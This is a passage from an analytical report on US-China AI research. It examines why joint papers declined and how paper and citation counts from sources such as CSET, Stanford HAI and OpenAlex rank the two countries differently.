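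China was still the leading partner of American AI researchers in 2024. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reports that China was also the leading partner of researchers in Britain and the EU, according to an analysis of the Dimensions database for 2000–2024. US–China papers outnumbered those of the next pair of countries by 2.5 to one in 2021, so the pair could keep first place even if its joint papers declined.

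Some researchers describe a much steeper decline than the counts show. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. He was speaking from personal observation, and the 141 papers at a single conference show that such work continues. He may still be right about new projects, because papers published in 2025 can come from partnerships that began many years earlier.

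### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It ended the programme in February 2022, after widespread criticism that investigators had singled out academics of Chinese descent. Prosecutions of a few researchers could have discouraged many others, since scientists who were never investigated might have dropped Chinese partners after hearing of a colleague's arrest.

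Four studies look for such effects, but none is specifically about AI. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) counted joint papers. Kitajima and Okamura summarise the other three, which are by Jia and colleagues (2022), Aghion and colleagues (2023), and a team led by the sociologist Yu Xie (2023).

| Study | Fields and data | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cai | All sciences; Web of Science, 2016–2021 | US–EU and China–EU papers | Joint US–China papers fell from 2.71% of world output in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021 |
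| Jia and colleagues | Life sciences; PubMed and Dimensions | US scientists with co-authors in other foreign countries | US scientists with Chinese co-authors received fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Several fields; Scopus | Researchers in China with earlier co-authors in Europe | Those with earlier US co-authors had less-cited papers and less eminent co-authors |
| Yu Xie and colleagues | Several fields; MAG and a survey | Earlier years | More Chinese scientists left the United States, and many were less willing to seek federal grants |

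Only Wagner and Cai measured the number of joint papers. They found that it fell 13% in two years as a share of world output. The other studies measured citations, co-authors' standing and departures, so they do not show how many joint papers the initiative prevented.

Jia's and Aghion's teams have the stronger designs for identifying a cause. They compared researchers who had ties between the United States and China with similar researchers whose foreign ties were to other countries, before and after 2018. A worldwide change, such as a slowdown in publishing, should affect both groups and cancel out. But the comparison cannot separate the initiative from other changes that affected only US–China ties, such as the trade disputes, export controls and tighter visa rules that came within about two years of it. The estimates are better read as the effect of worsening relations as a whole.

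A drop in citations is also hard to interpret, because researchers in China are part of the audience for joint papers. If they began to cite American partners less, Jia's team would find fewer citations even if the research was as good as before.

Joint work may have suffered more in the life sciences than in AI. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began its own inquiries into foreign ties in 2018, and biologists whose laboratories depended on its grants had a lot to lose. AI researchers had more alternatives, including company funding. But AI was still directly affected. The South China Morning Post reported that American universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cut research ties with Chinese technology companies such as Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

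The timing in AI fits the initiative poorly. China's rate of collaboration with the United States began to slip in 2017, a year before the initiative started. If the initiative had frightened American researchers away from joint work, one would expect the decline to appear first in American papers, but these were increasingly likely to include Chinese partners up to 2021. Conference papers often appear within a year of submission, so a strong effect should have been visible by then. The initiative may have slowed the growth of joint work, and it may have discouraged partnerships whose absence became visible only later. It better explains the decline across science as a whole, where Wagner and Cai found that the proportion of American papers with a Chinese partner began to fall around 2019.

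### Whether the pandemic could explain the downturn

COVID-19 closed laboratories, stopped most travel and kept China's borders largely shut from March 2020 until January 2023. Kitajima and Okamura argue that the pandemic cannot be the only cause of the downturn, because it affected every country, but the US and China were the only pair in their study that stopped drawing closer.

China's partnerships with Europe and Japan are the most useful comparison, because the same border closures affected them. Wagner and Cai found that China–EU papers kept growing as a share of world output in 2021, though more slowly. If travel restrictions in China alone had caused the US–China decline, China–EU papers should have declined too.

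But the same restrictions can harm one partnership more than another. AlShebli et al. found that scientists who have moved between the United States and China write far more joint papers than their colleagues. If US–China work depends more on these scientists than China–EU work depends on those who have moved between China and Europe, a halt to travel would reduce US–China work more. Testing this would require the same comparison for scientists who moved between China and Europe.

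Wagner and Cai also argue from timing, dating the decline to 2019, before the pandemic. By their own figures, though, joint papers' share of world output peaked in 2019 and fell in 2020 and 2021. A weaker form of their argument still holds, because journal papers usually take many months to write and review, so a large part of those published in 2020 must have come from projects begun before the pandemic.

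The data were retrieved from Web of Science on 28 January 2022, when it was still adding papers from 2021. The same problem misled readers of the AI Index, but it matters less here because the figures are shares of world output. Late records distort these shares only if joint papers are added later than others.

The contrast with other pairs is also less sharp than Wagner and Cai's abstract suggests. US–EU papers fell from 4.49% of world output in 2016 to 4.17% in 2021, a 7% decline. Part of this decline must come from China's rapid growth, which raised the world total and so reduced the share of any pair that grew more slowly than the total. The US–China share still fell faster, by 13% in two years.

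Computer science, the category closest to AI, shows a similar pattern. The US–China share of the world's computer science papers fell between 2020 and 2021, the US–EU share declined steadily, and the China–EU share rose. But Wagner and Cai counted only articles and reviews, so they missed conference papers, which matter most in this field. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) found signs of a broader slowdown in 2019–2021, affecting joint work among China, the EU and the United States as well as their work with other countries.

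The US–China pair might also have turned when others did not because Kitajima and Okamura's measure of closeness depends on the relative size of the two countries' output. If joint papers grow in proportion to the square root of the product of American and Chinese output, closeness rises while China is catching up, stops rising when the two are equal, and falls as China pulls ahead. The two countries were roughly level in OpenAlex around 2020, whereas China had passed Japan and Britain much earlier. But the effect is small at first. A Chinese lead of 30% would lower the measure by less than 1%, so relative size could explain why the countries stopped drawing closer but hardly explains a marked separation.

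Kitajima and Okamura are therefore probably right that the pandemic was not the only cause. They also associate the divergence with geopolitics, which is plausible, but their comparison does not identify a particular policy or show how much of the change came from politics.

### Visas and students

Visa limits tend to reduce joint papers slowly, because they reduce the number of people who will later write them. The United States tightened its scrutiny of Chinese students and visiting scholars in 2018. In May 2020 it barred many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it considered part of China's effort to use civilian research for military purposes. A doctoral student these rules kept out in 2020 might have published a first joint paper in 2022 and continued to work with colleagues in China for years.

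Wagner and Cai report that visas for Chinese students fell in 2020 to 10% of their pre-pandemic level. Closed consulates and cancelled flights must account for much of that drop, so it does not measure the effect of the new rules. They also found that the share of joint US–China papers with an author who listed institutions in both countries fell significantly between 2018 and 2021. This may reflect fewer exchanges, or researchers who kept working with their partners but stopped declaring a second post.

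*Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has continued to fall since the borders reopened. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. That is one person's experience, and it may reflect better opportunities in China as well as obstacles in the United States. Whatever the cause, fewer students now would mean fewer joint papers in the late 2020s, even if political relations improved immediately.

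### China's reduced need for partners

As China's universities improved and its research output grew, researchers in China could find more of the expertise they needed at home. China's share of papers on 74 critical technologies rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing conference proceedings, told The Wire China that 40% of its 40,000 articles in 2025 had a corresponding author in China, double the proportion in 2020.

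This explanation fits how early the change came in AI. China's international collaboration rate in AI was already lower in 2022 than in 2015, so Chinese researchers were turning from foreign partners in general towards domestic ones. It also explains how joint papers could keep increasing while making up a smaller share of China's output, without any American policy causing it.

But a general turn towards domestic partners should have reduced the proportion of Chinese papers with European partners too. Wagner and Cai found that, across all sciences, the proportion of Chinese papers with an American partner fell from 12% to 8% between 2016 and 2021, while the proportion with an EU partner did not fall. China's growth alone cannot explain this difference, so something specific to the US–China relationship must have contributed. Political tension is the most obvious candidate. The same comparison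 for AI papers would show whether this is also true of AI.

Help with English may be another reason Chinese authors need foreign partners less. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined 76,338 papers by non-native English speakers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. The odds that such a paper had an English-speaking co-author fell in 2020 and 2021, partly recovered in 2022 and then dropped again. By 2025 they were 36% lower than in 2019. If half of these papers had had an English-speaking co-author in 2019, that fall in odds would mean about 39% had one in 2025.

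The second drop followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots can do some of the editing that authors used to ask English-speaking colleagues to do. But the study covers authors from many countries, and *PLOS ONE* publishes research from all the sciences. The study also cannot separate the effect of better writing tools from the effect of changes in who submits to the journal. If writing tools reduce the need for foreign co-authors, they should affect China's papers with Britain and Australia as much as its papers with the United States.

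### Chinese policy

China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 supported foreign collaboration, as Wagner and Cai point out. A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy research organisation, argues that China has since moved from seeking integration into global science to using cooperation for strategic purposes. Such a shift would favour partners who offer something China lacks or who carry little political risk.

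The two governments revised their 1979 science and technology agreement in 2024. Simon and Wagner (2025) want to build on it with a policy of "smart openness", which would combine continued cooperation with clear security rules. The agreement has limited relevance to AI because it covers basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies. Most joint AI papers also come from universities, whose researchers do not need a government agreement to write together.

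In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to bar institutions on a broad list of US-sanctioned organisations, including dozens of Chinese ones. They withdrew the rule four days later, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had withdrawn funding for researchers who wanted to attend and had called for a boycott. The association also refused to count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work, and kept that policy after the apology.

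Some Chinese researchers told The Wire China that they or their colleagues might not submit papers to NeurIPS 2026, partly for fear of harming their careers. Those papers could include work with American co-authors, so the number of joint papers there could fall even if no partnership ended. The co-authors could send the same work to ICLR, ICML or a journal, and a count limited to NeurIPS would then show a decline in collaboration when only the place of publication had changed.

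## What citations add to the count of papers

A count of papers gives a paper nobody reads the same weight as a paper thousands of researchers build on. Analysts therefore also count citations, which are references to a paper in later papers. On most measures, China overtook the United States later in citations than in number of papers, and on some the United States still leads in citations.

### From citations to national shares

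The simplest measure is a country's share of all citations, but a few famous papers can greatly affect it. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez, 2024) examined 2,394 articles with at least 100 citations each. A single article on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, received 3.7% of their citations. Most of its authors worked in Montreal, and Canada had the highest average of the ten leading countries, at 348 citations per article. Without that article, Canada's average would be about 217, below Britain's 282.

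A country's share of the most-cited 10% or 1% of papers is less sensitive to such outliers, because each paper above the threshold counts once. This share still grows with a country's output, so a country that publishes many papers can lead even if only a small fraction of them reach the threshold.

Comparing papers of different ages or fields requires a further correction, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) describes field-weighted citation impact, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same year, discipline and type. A score of 1.0 is the world average, and 0.75 means 25% fewer citations than average. A 2010 paper with 40 citations scores 2.0 if the average for its group is 20, while a 2019 paper with 12 citations scores 3.0 if the average for its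 group is 4.

Paper counts, average citations and counts of highly cited papers can rank two countries differently even with perfect data. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 AI papers in a year, with an average of 10 citations each. American researchers write 150 of them, averaging 16 citations, and Chinese researchers write 300, averaging 9. The most-cited 10% includes 28 American papers and 26 Chinese ones.

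| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 15% | 30% |
| Share of citations | 24% | 27% |
| Citations relative to the world average | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of the top 10% | 28% | 26% |

### Why journals and conferences disagree

China first overtook the United States in citations of AI journal papers in 2020, with 20.7% of the world total to 19.8%, according to the 2021 AI Index. The United States had 40.1% of citations of conference papers that year and China had 11.8%, although Microsoft Academic Graph's conference data for 2020 were incomplete.

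Stanford HAI's next edition used CSET's data and found the same split for 2021. China led in journal citations by 27.8% to 17.5%, while the United States led in conference citations by 29.5% to 15.3%. The American share of conference citations appears to have fallen by more than ten percentage points within a year, probably mainly because the data supplier changed.

Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of papers shows how often its average paper is cited relative to the average for all papers. The last column below compares the two countries' results, assuming that each year's citations are to papers published that year. The 2024 figures come from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, which covers all types of venue.

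| Papers | US share of papers | US share of citations | Chinese share of papers | Chinese share of citations | Citations per US paper, relative to a Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, 2020 | 12.3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 1.4 |
| Journals, 2021 | 13.7% | 17.5% | 31.0% | 27.8% | 1.4 |
| Conferences, 2021 | 16.9% | 29.5% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 3.2 |
| All venues, 2024 | 7.3% | 12.6% | 17.8% | 20.6% | 1.5 |

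China's lead in total citations therefore comes from its larger number of papers. American journal papers attracted 1.4 times as many citations on average, so China needed about 1.4 times as many journal papers to match the US citation total, and it had 1.5 times as many in 2020. For conference papers, it would have needed 3.2 times as many in 2021, but it had only 1.6 times as many.

The gap is wider at conferences because American researchers publish a larger proportion of their conference papers at top conferences. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, an earlier CSET brief, found that American researchers contributed to 51% of papers at 13 top AI conferences in 2019, down from 55% in 2010, and Chinese researchers to 31%, up from 13%. Compared with the two countries' shares of all conference papers in 2021, these figures imply that an American conference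 paper was about 2.7 times as likely as a Chinese one to come from a top conference. That could account for most of the difference in citations.

### The most-cited papers

CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* found that the United States had more papers in the top 10% of AI research from 2010 to 2015, and that China moved ahead in 2016. The earlier CSET brief used the top 5% and found that Chinese output rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019.

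Murdick and colleagues, also at CSET, found that China took the lead in the top 1% in 2018, a year before the top 5% reached parity. If the American advantage is greatest among the most influential papers, the stricter threshold should normally give the later date. The order is probably reversed because the analyses selected AI papers differently. The top-5% analysis used groups of papers linked by citations, while the other two used classifiers.

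Sarah Dai reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the Allen Institute for AI expected China to overtake the United States in the most-cited half of papers that year and in the most-cited 10% in 2020. The institute based its forecast on about two million papers published up to 2018. By CSET's later count, China had already been ahead in the most-cited 10% for three years.

CSET counts joint papers for both countries, but they don't explain China's lead. They made up 28% of American and about 17% of Chinese highly cited AI papers in 2021. Both percentages describe the same papers, so China must have had about 1.65 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Leaving out joint papers would raise that ratio to about 1.9. CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers without foreign partners.

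The ranking is less certain within parts of AI. For 2018–2022, CSET found that China had more highly cited papers in AI as a whole, but the United States had more in both machine learning and language processing. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about equal in language processing. It searched Web of Science by keyword and used fractional counting, whereas CSET used subject labels in its own merged database and whole counting. They also calculated the top 10% within different groups of papers.

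China's lead in the whole field therefore probably depends on other areas, such as computer vision. CSET's earlier brief found that China's high-impact work was concentrated in general computer vision, surveillance and industrial applications. American work was concentrated in new deep-learning methods, including transformers (the design behind most language models), and in AI ethics and safety.

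Poleg leaves out most computer vision research and still finds China ahead in the top 10% of papers by citations, so China's lead does not depend entirely on that field. The chart ends in 2022 because Poleg allows three years for citations to accumulate.

The United States still leads among the most-cited papers. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI counts American affiliations on 64 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021 and 46 of the top 100 of 2024, while China's count rises from 33 to 41. Hong Kong is counted separately and appears on 15 of the 2024 papers. If at least six of those have no mainland affiliation, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead of the United States.

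Over a longer period the American lead looks much larger. Among articles from 1991–2022 in the Science Citation Index Expanded with at least 100 citations, Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez found 1,066 from the United States (45%) and 376 from China (16%). But an article from 1995 had 27 years to reach 100 citations and one from 2021 had less than two, so the fixed threshold favours older papers and therefore the United States. The index also leaves out most conference papers.

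Many of those articles aren't about AI. The search included the abbreviation "AI", which usually means artificial insemination in *Theriogenology*, *Journal of Dairy Science* and *Animal Reproduction Science*. The researchers excluded many irrelevant uses, but these three journals still account for 87 of the 292 articles in the ten leading journals. If 30% of all the articles were irrelevant and four-fifths of those were American, the United States would still have about 490, more than China's uncorrected 376. The American lead is probably real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

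### Results for 2024 and 2025

Recent estimates range from a narrow American lead to a very large Chinese one. *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports Nature Index data for AI papers in top journals. The United States had 42.9% of the citations in 2024 and China had 40.2%. In 2020 the United States had about 302,200 citations, about twice China's 144,800.

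Daniel Hook, the chief executive of Digital Science, found China in a much stronger position using the company's Dimensions database. Ellis reports that China had more than 40% of global "citation attention" in AI in 2024, and that its lead had grown rapidly over the previous seven years. Ellis does not define "citation attention" or give the American percentage. Hook also defined AI narrowly, counting about 60,000 papers worldwide in 2024, compared with 258,000 in the AI Index.

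Hung estimates from OpenAlex that China had about 48% of high-impact AI publications in 2025, compared with about 38% of all AI publications. The United States had 13% to 14% of both. Papers from 2025 had only months to be cited, so the high-impact share could change considerably.

Hung's figures for citations per paper are harder to accept. They show American papers averaging about 15 citations in 2025 and Chinese papers about 38, with China overtaking the United States around 2018–2019. Papers published in 2025 could hardly have averaged 38 citations when Hung analysed them in late 2025 and early 2026. Hung also writes that the United States had the highest citation impact per paper throughout the period, which contradicts the figures showing China overtaking it. The AI Index uses the same database, and its figures for 2024 imply that American papers averaged about 50% more citations than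 Chinese papers.

| Measure | Source | When China drew level or moved ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of AI papers | CSET | 2016 |
| Top 1% of AI papers | Murdick and colleagues | 2018 |
| Citations per paper | Hung | About 2018–2019, but doubtful |
| Top 5% of AI papers | CSET | Level in 2019 |
| Journal citations | Stanford HAI | 2020 |
| Top 10%, excluding most vision papers | Poleg | By 2022 |
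| Conference citations | Stanford HAI | Still behind in 2021 |
| Citations in top journals | Yicai | Still behind in 2024 |
| 100 most-cited papers of the year | Stanford HAI | Still behind in 2024 |

### Citation delays and home audiences

Citation delays affect the two countries equally only if their papers attract citations at the same speed. American papers probably attract them sooner, because American researchers post more preprints, which others can cite months before formal publication. In 2021, 32.5% of AI papers on preprint servers and in other repositories had an American affiliation and 16.6% a Chinese one. If American papers are cited sooner, early counts favour the United States, and waiting longer would strengthen China's position. Poleg's three-year delay does not put the United States back in front, but a shift of a few papers could change the order in the top 100 for 2024.

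Researchers' tendency to cite colleagues in their own country makes a larger difference. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers received only 35% of their citations from outside China, though the number of foreign citations had risen steadily. The two countries had reached parity in the top 5%, but American papers had more international citations. Counting only citations from abroad would therefore put the United States ahead again among these papers.

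Favouritism explains at most part of the 65% of citations to Chinese papers that come from China. China produced 31% of AI journal papers in 2021, so about 31% of citations to any country's papers would come from China if nationality had no effect on citation. The actual share for Chinese papers is about twice that. Some of the excess may come from subject matter, since Chinese researchers are more likely to build on one another's work in areas where China specialises.

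For journals as a whole, which country leads in foreign citations depends on how often Americans cite other Americans. If 35% of citations to Chinese journal papers in 2021 came from abroad, those foreign citations would make up 9.7% of the world's journal citations. The United States would then lead only if less than 44% of citations to its own journal papers came from Americans. Without the actual US percentage, it is unclear which country would lead.

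### Bonuses and retractions

Bonuses for publishing should inflate the number of papers more than the number of citations, because a university can pay its staff to publish but cannot easily pay researchers elsewhere to cite their work. But some Chinese universities paid more for papers in journals with high citation averages, which gave authors a reason to seek a wider audience.

The number of Chinese papers among each year's 100 most cited kept rising after the government ordered an end to such bonuses in February 2020, so bonuses do not easily explain the recent gains.

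Too few papers have been retracted to change China's current lead over the United States in journals. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles after finding manipulated peer review. Many had Chinese authors, and some of the affected journals covered computing. Even under the extreme assumption that 8,000 of these articles were Chinese AI papers from 2021, removing them from CSET's data would leave China with about 45,000 AI journal papers, still almost twice the American total. If those articles had been cited as often as other Chinese papers, China's share of journal citations would fall from 27.8% to about 25%, against 18% for the United States.

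The 2020 crossover is much more fragile. China's lead in journal citations that year was only 0.9 percentage points, so removing 5% of the citations to its papers would put the United States back in front. Retractions, or citations that authors trade, could have changed the crossover date by about a year without affecting China's larger lead in 2021.

### Company research, models and code

Databases that exclude preprints omit some public company research. CSET notes that most of the publications on OpenAI's website are arXiv preprints, and that one of them ranked in the top 1% of computer science papers from 2019. Citation counts from Scopus or Web of Science will therefore miss some influential American work.

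Other research never appears in a paper. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI identified for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Yet companies wrote six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 for 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Citation delays may explain part of the drop, but companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models.

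Secrecy at American companies cannot plausibly explain China's lead in the number of papers. The AI Index's shares for 2024 correspond to about 45,800 Chinese papers and 18,800 American ones, and about a quarter of the American papers came from industry. To account for the gap, American companies would have to have withheld about 27,000 papers, almost six times as many as they published.

A few unpublished papers could matter much more among the most cited. The United States led China by five papers in the top 100 for 2024, and the number of top-100 papers written by companies had fallen by 13 in two years. If American companies had published their most important work as openly as before, the American lead would probably have been larger. The objection is probably weaker for the crossovers of 2016–2020, because companies were more open then. In 2020 developers released the training code for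 about as many notable models as they withheld it for, but by 2025 they withheld it for 80 of 95.

The United States leads China in notable models in both published counts for 2025. The 2026 report lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35. The American total is about 1.7 times the Chinese one in both. But Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for their citations, so the counts don't cover every model and aren't wholly independent of papers.

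The United States also leads in shared AI code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. In 2025, American developers had 31.7% of the AI projects there with at least ten stars (marks of approval from users), and Chinese developers had 11.0%. American projects had 30 million stars and Chinese ones 9 million. Stanford HAI warns that the count leaves out Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese developers use instead. To match the American number of projects, China would need about 43,000 of similar popularity on those sites, nearly two for every one it has on GitHub.
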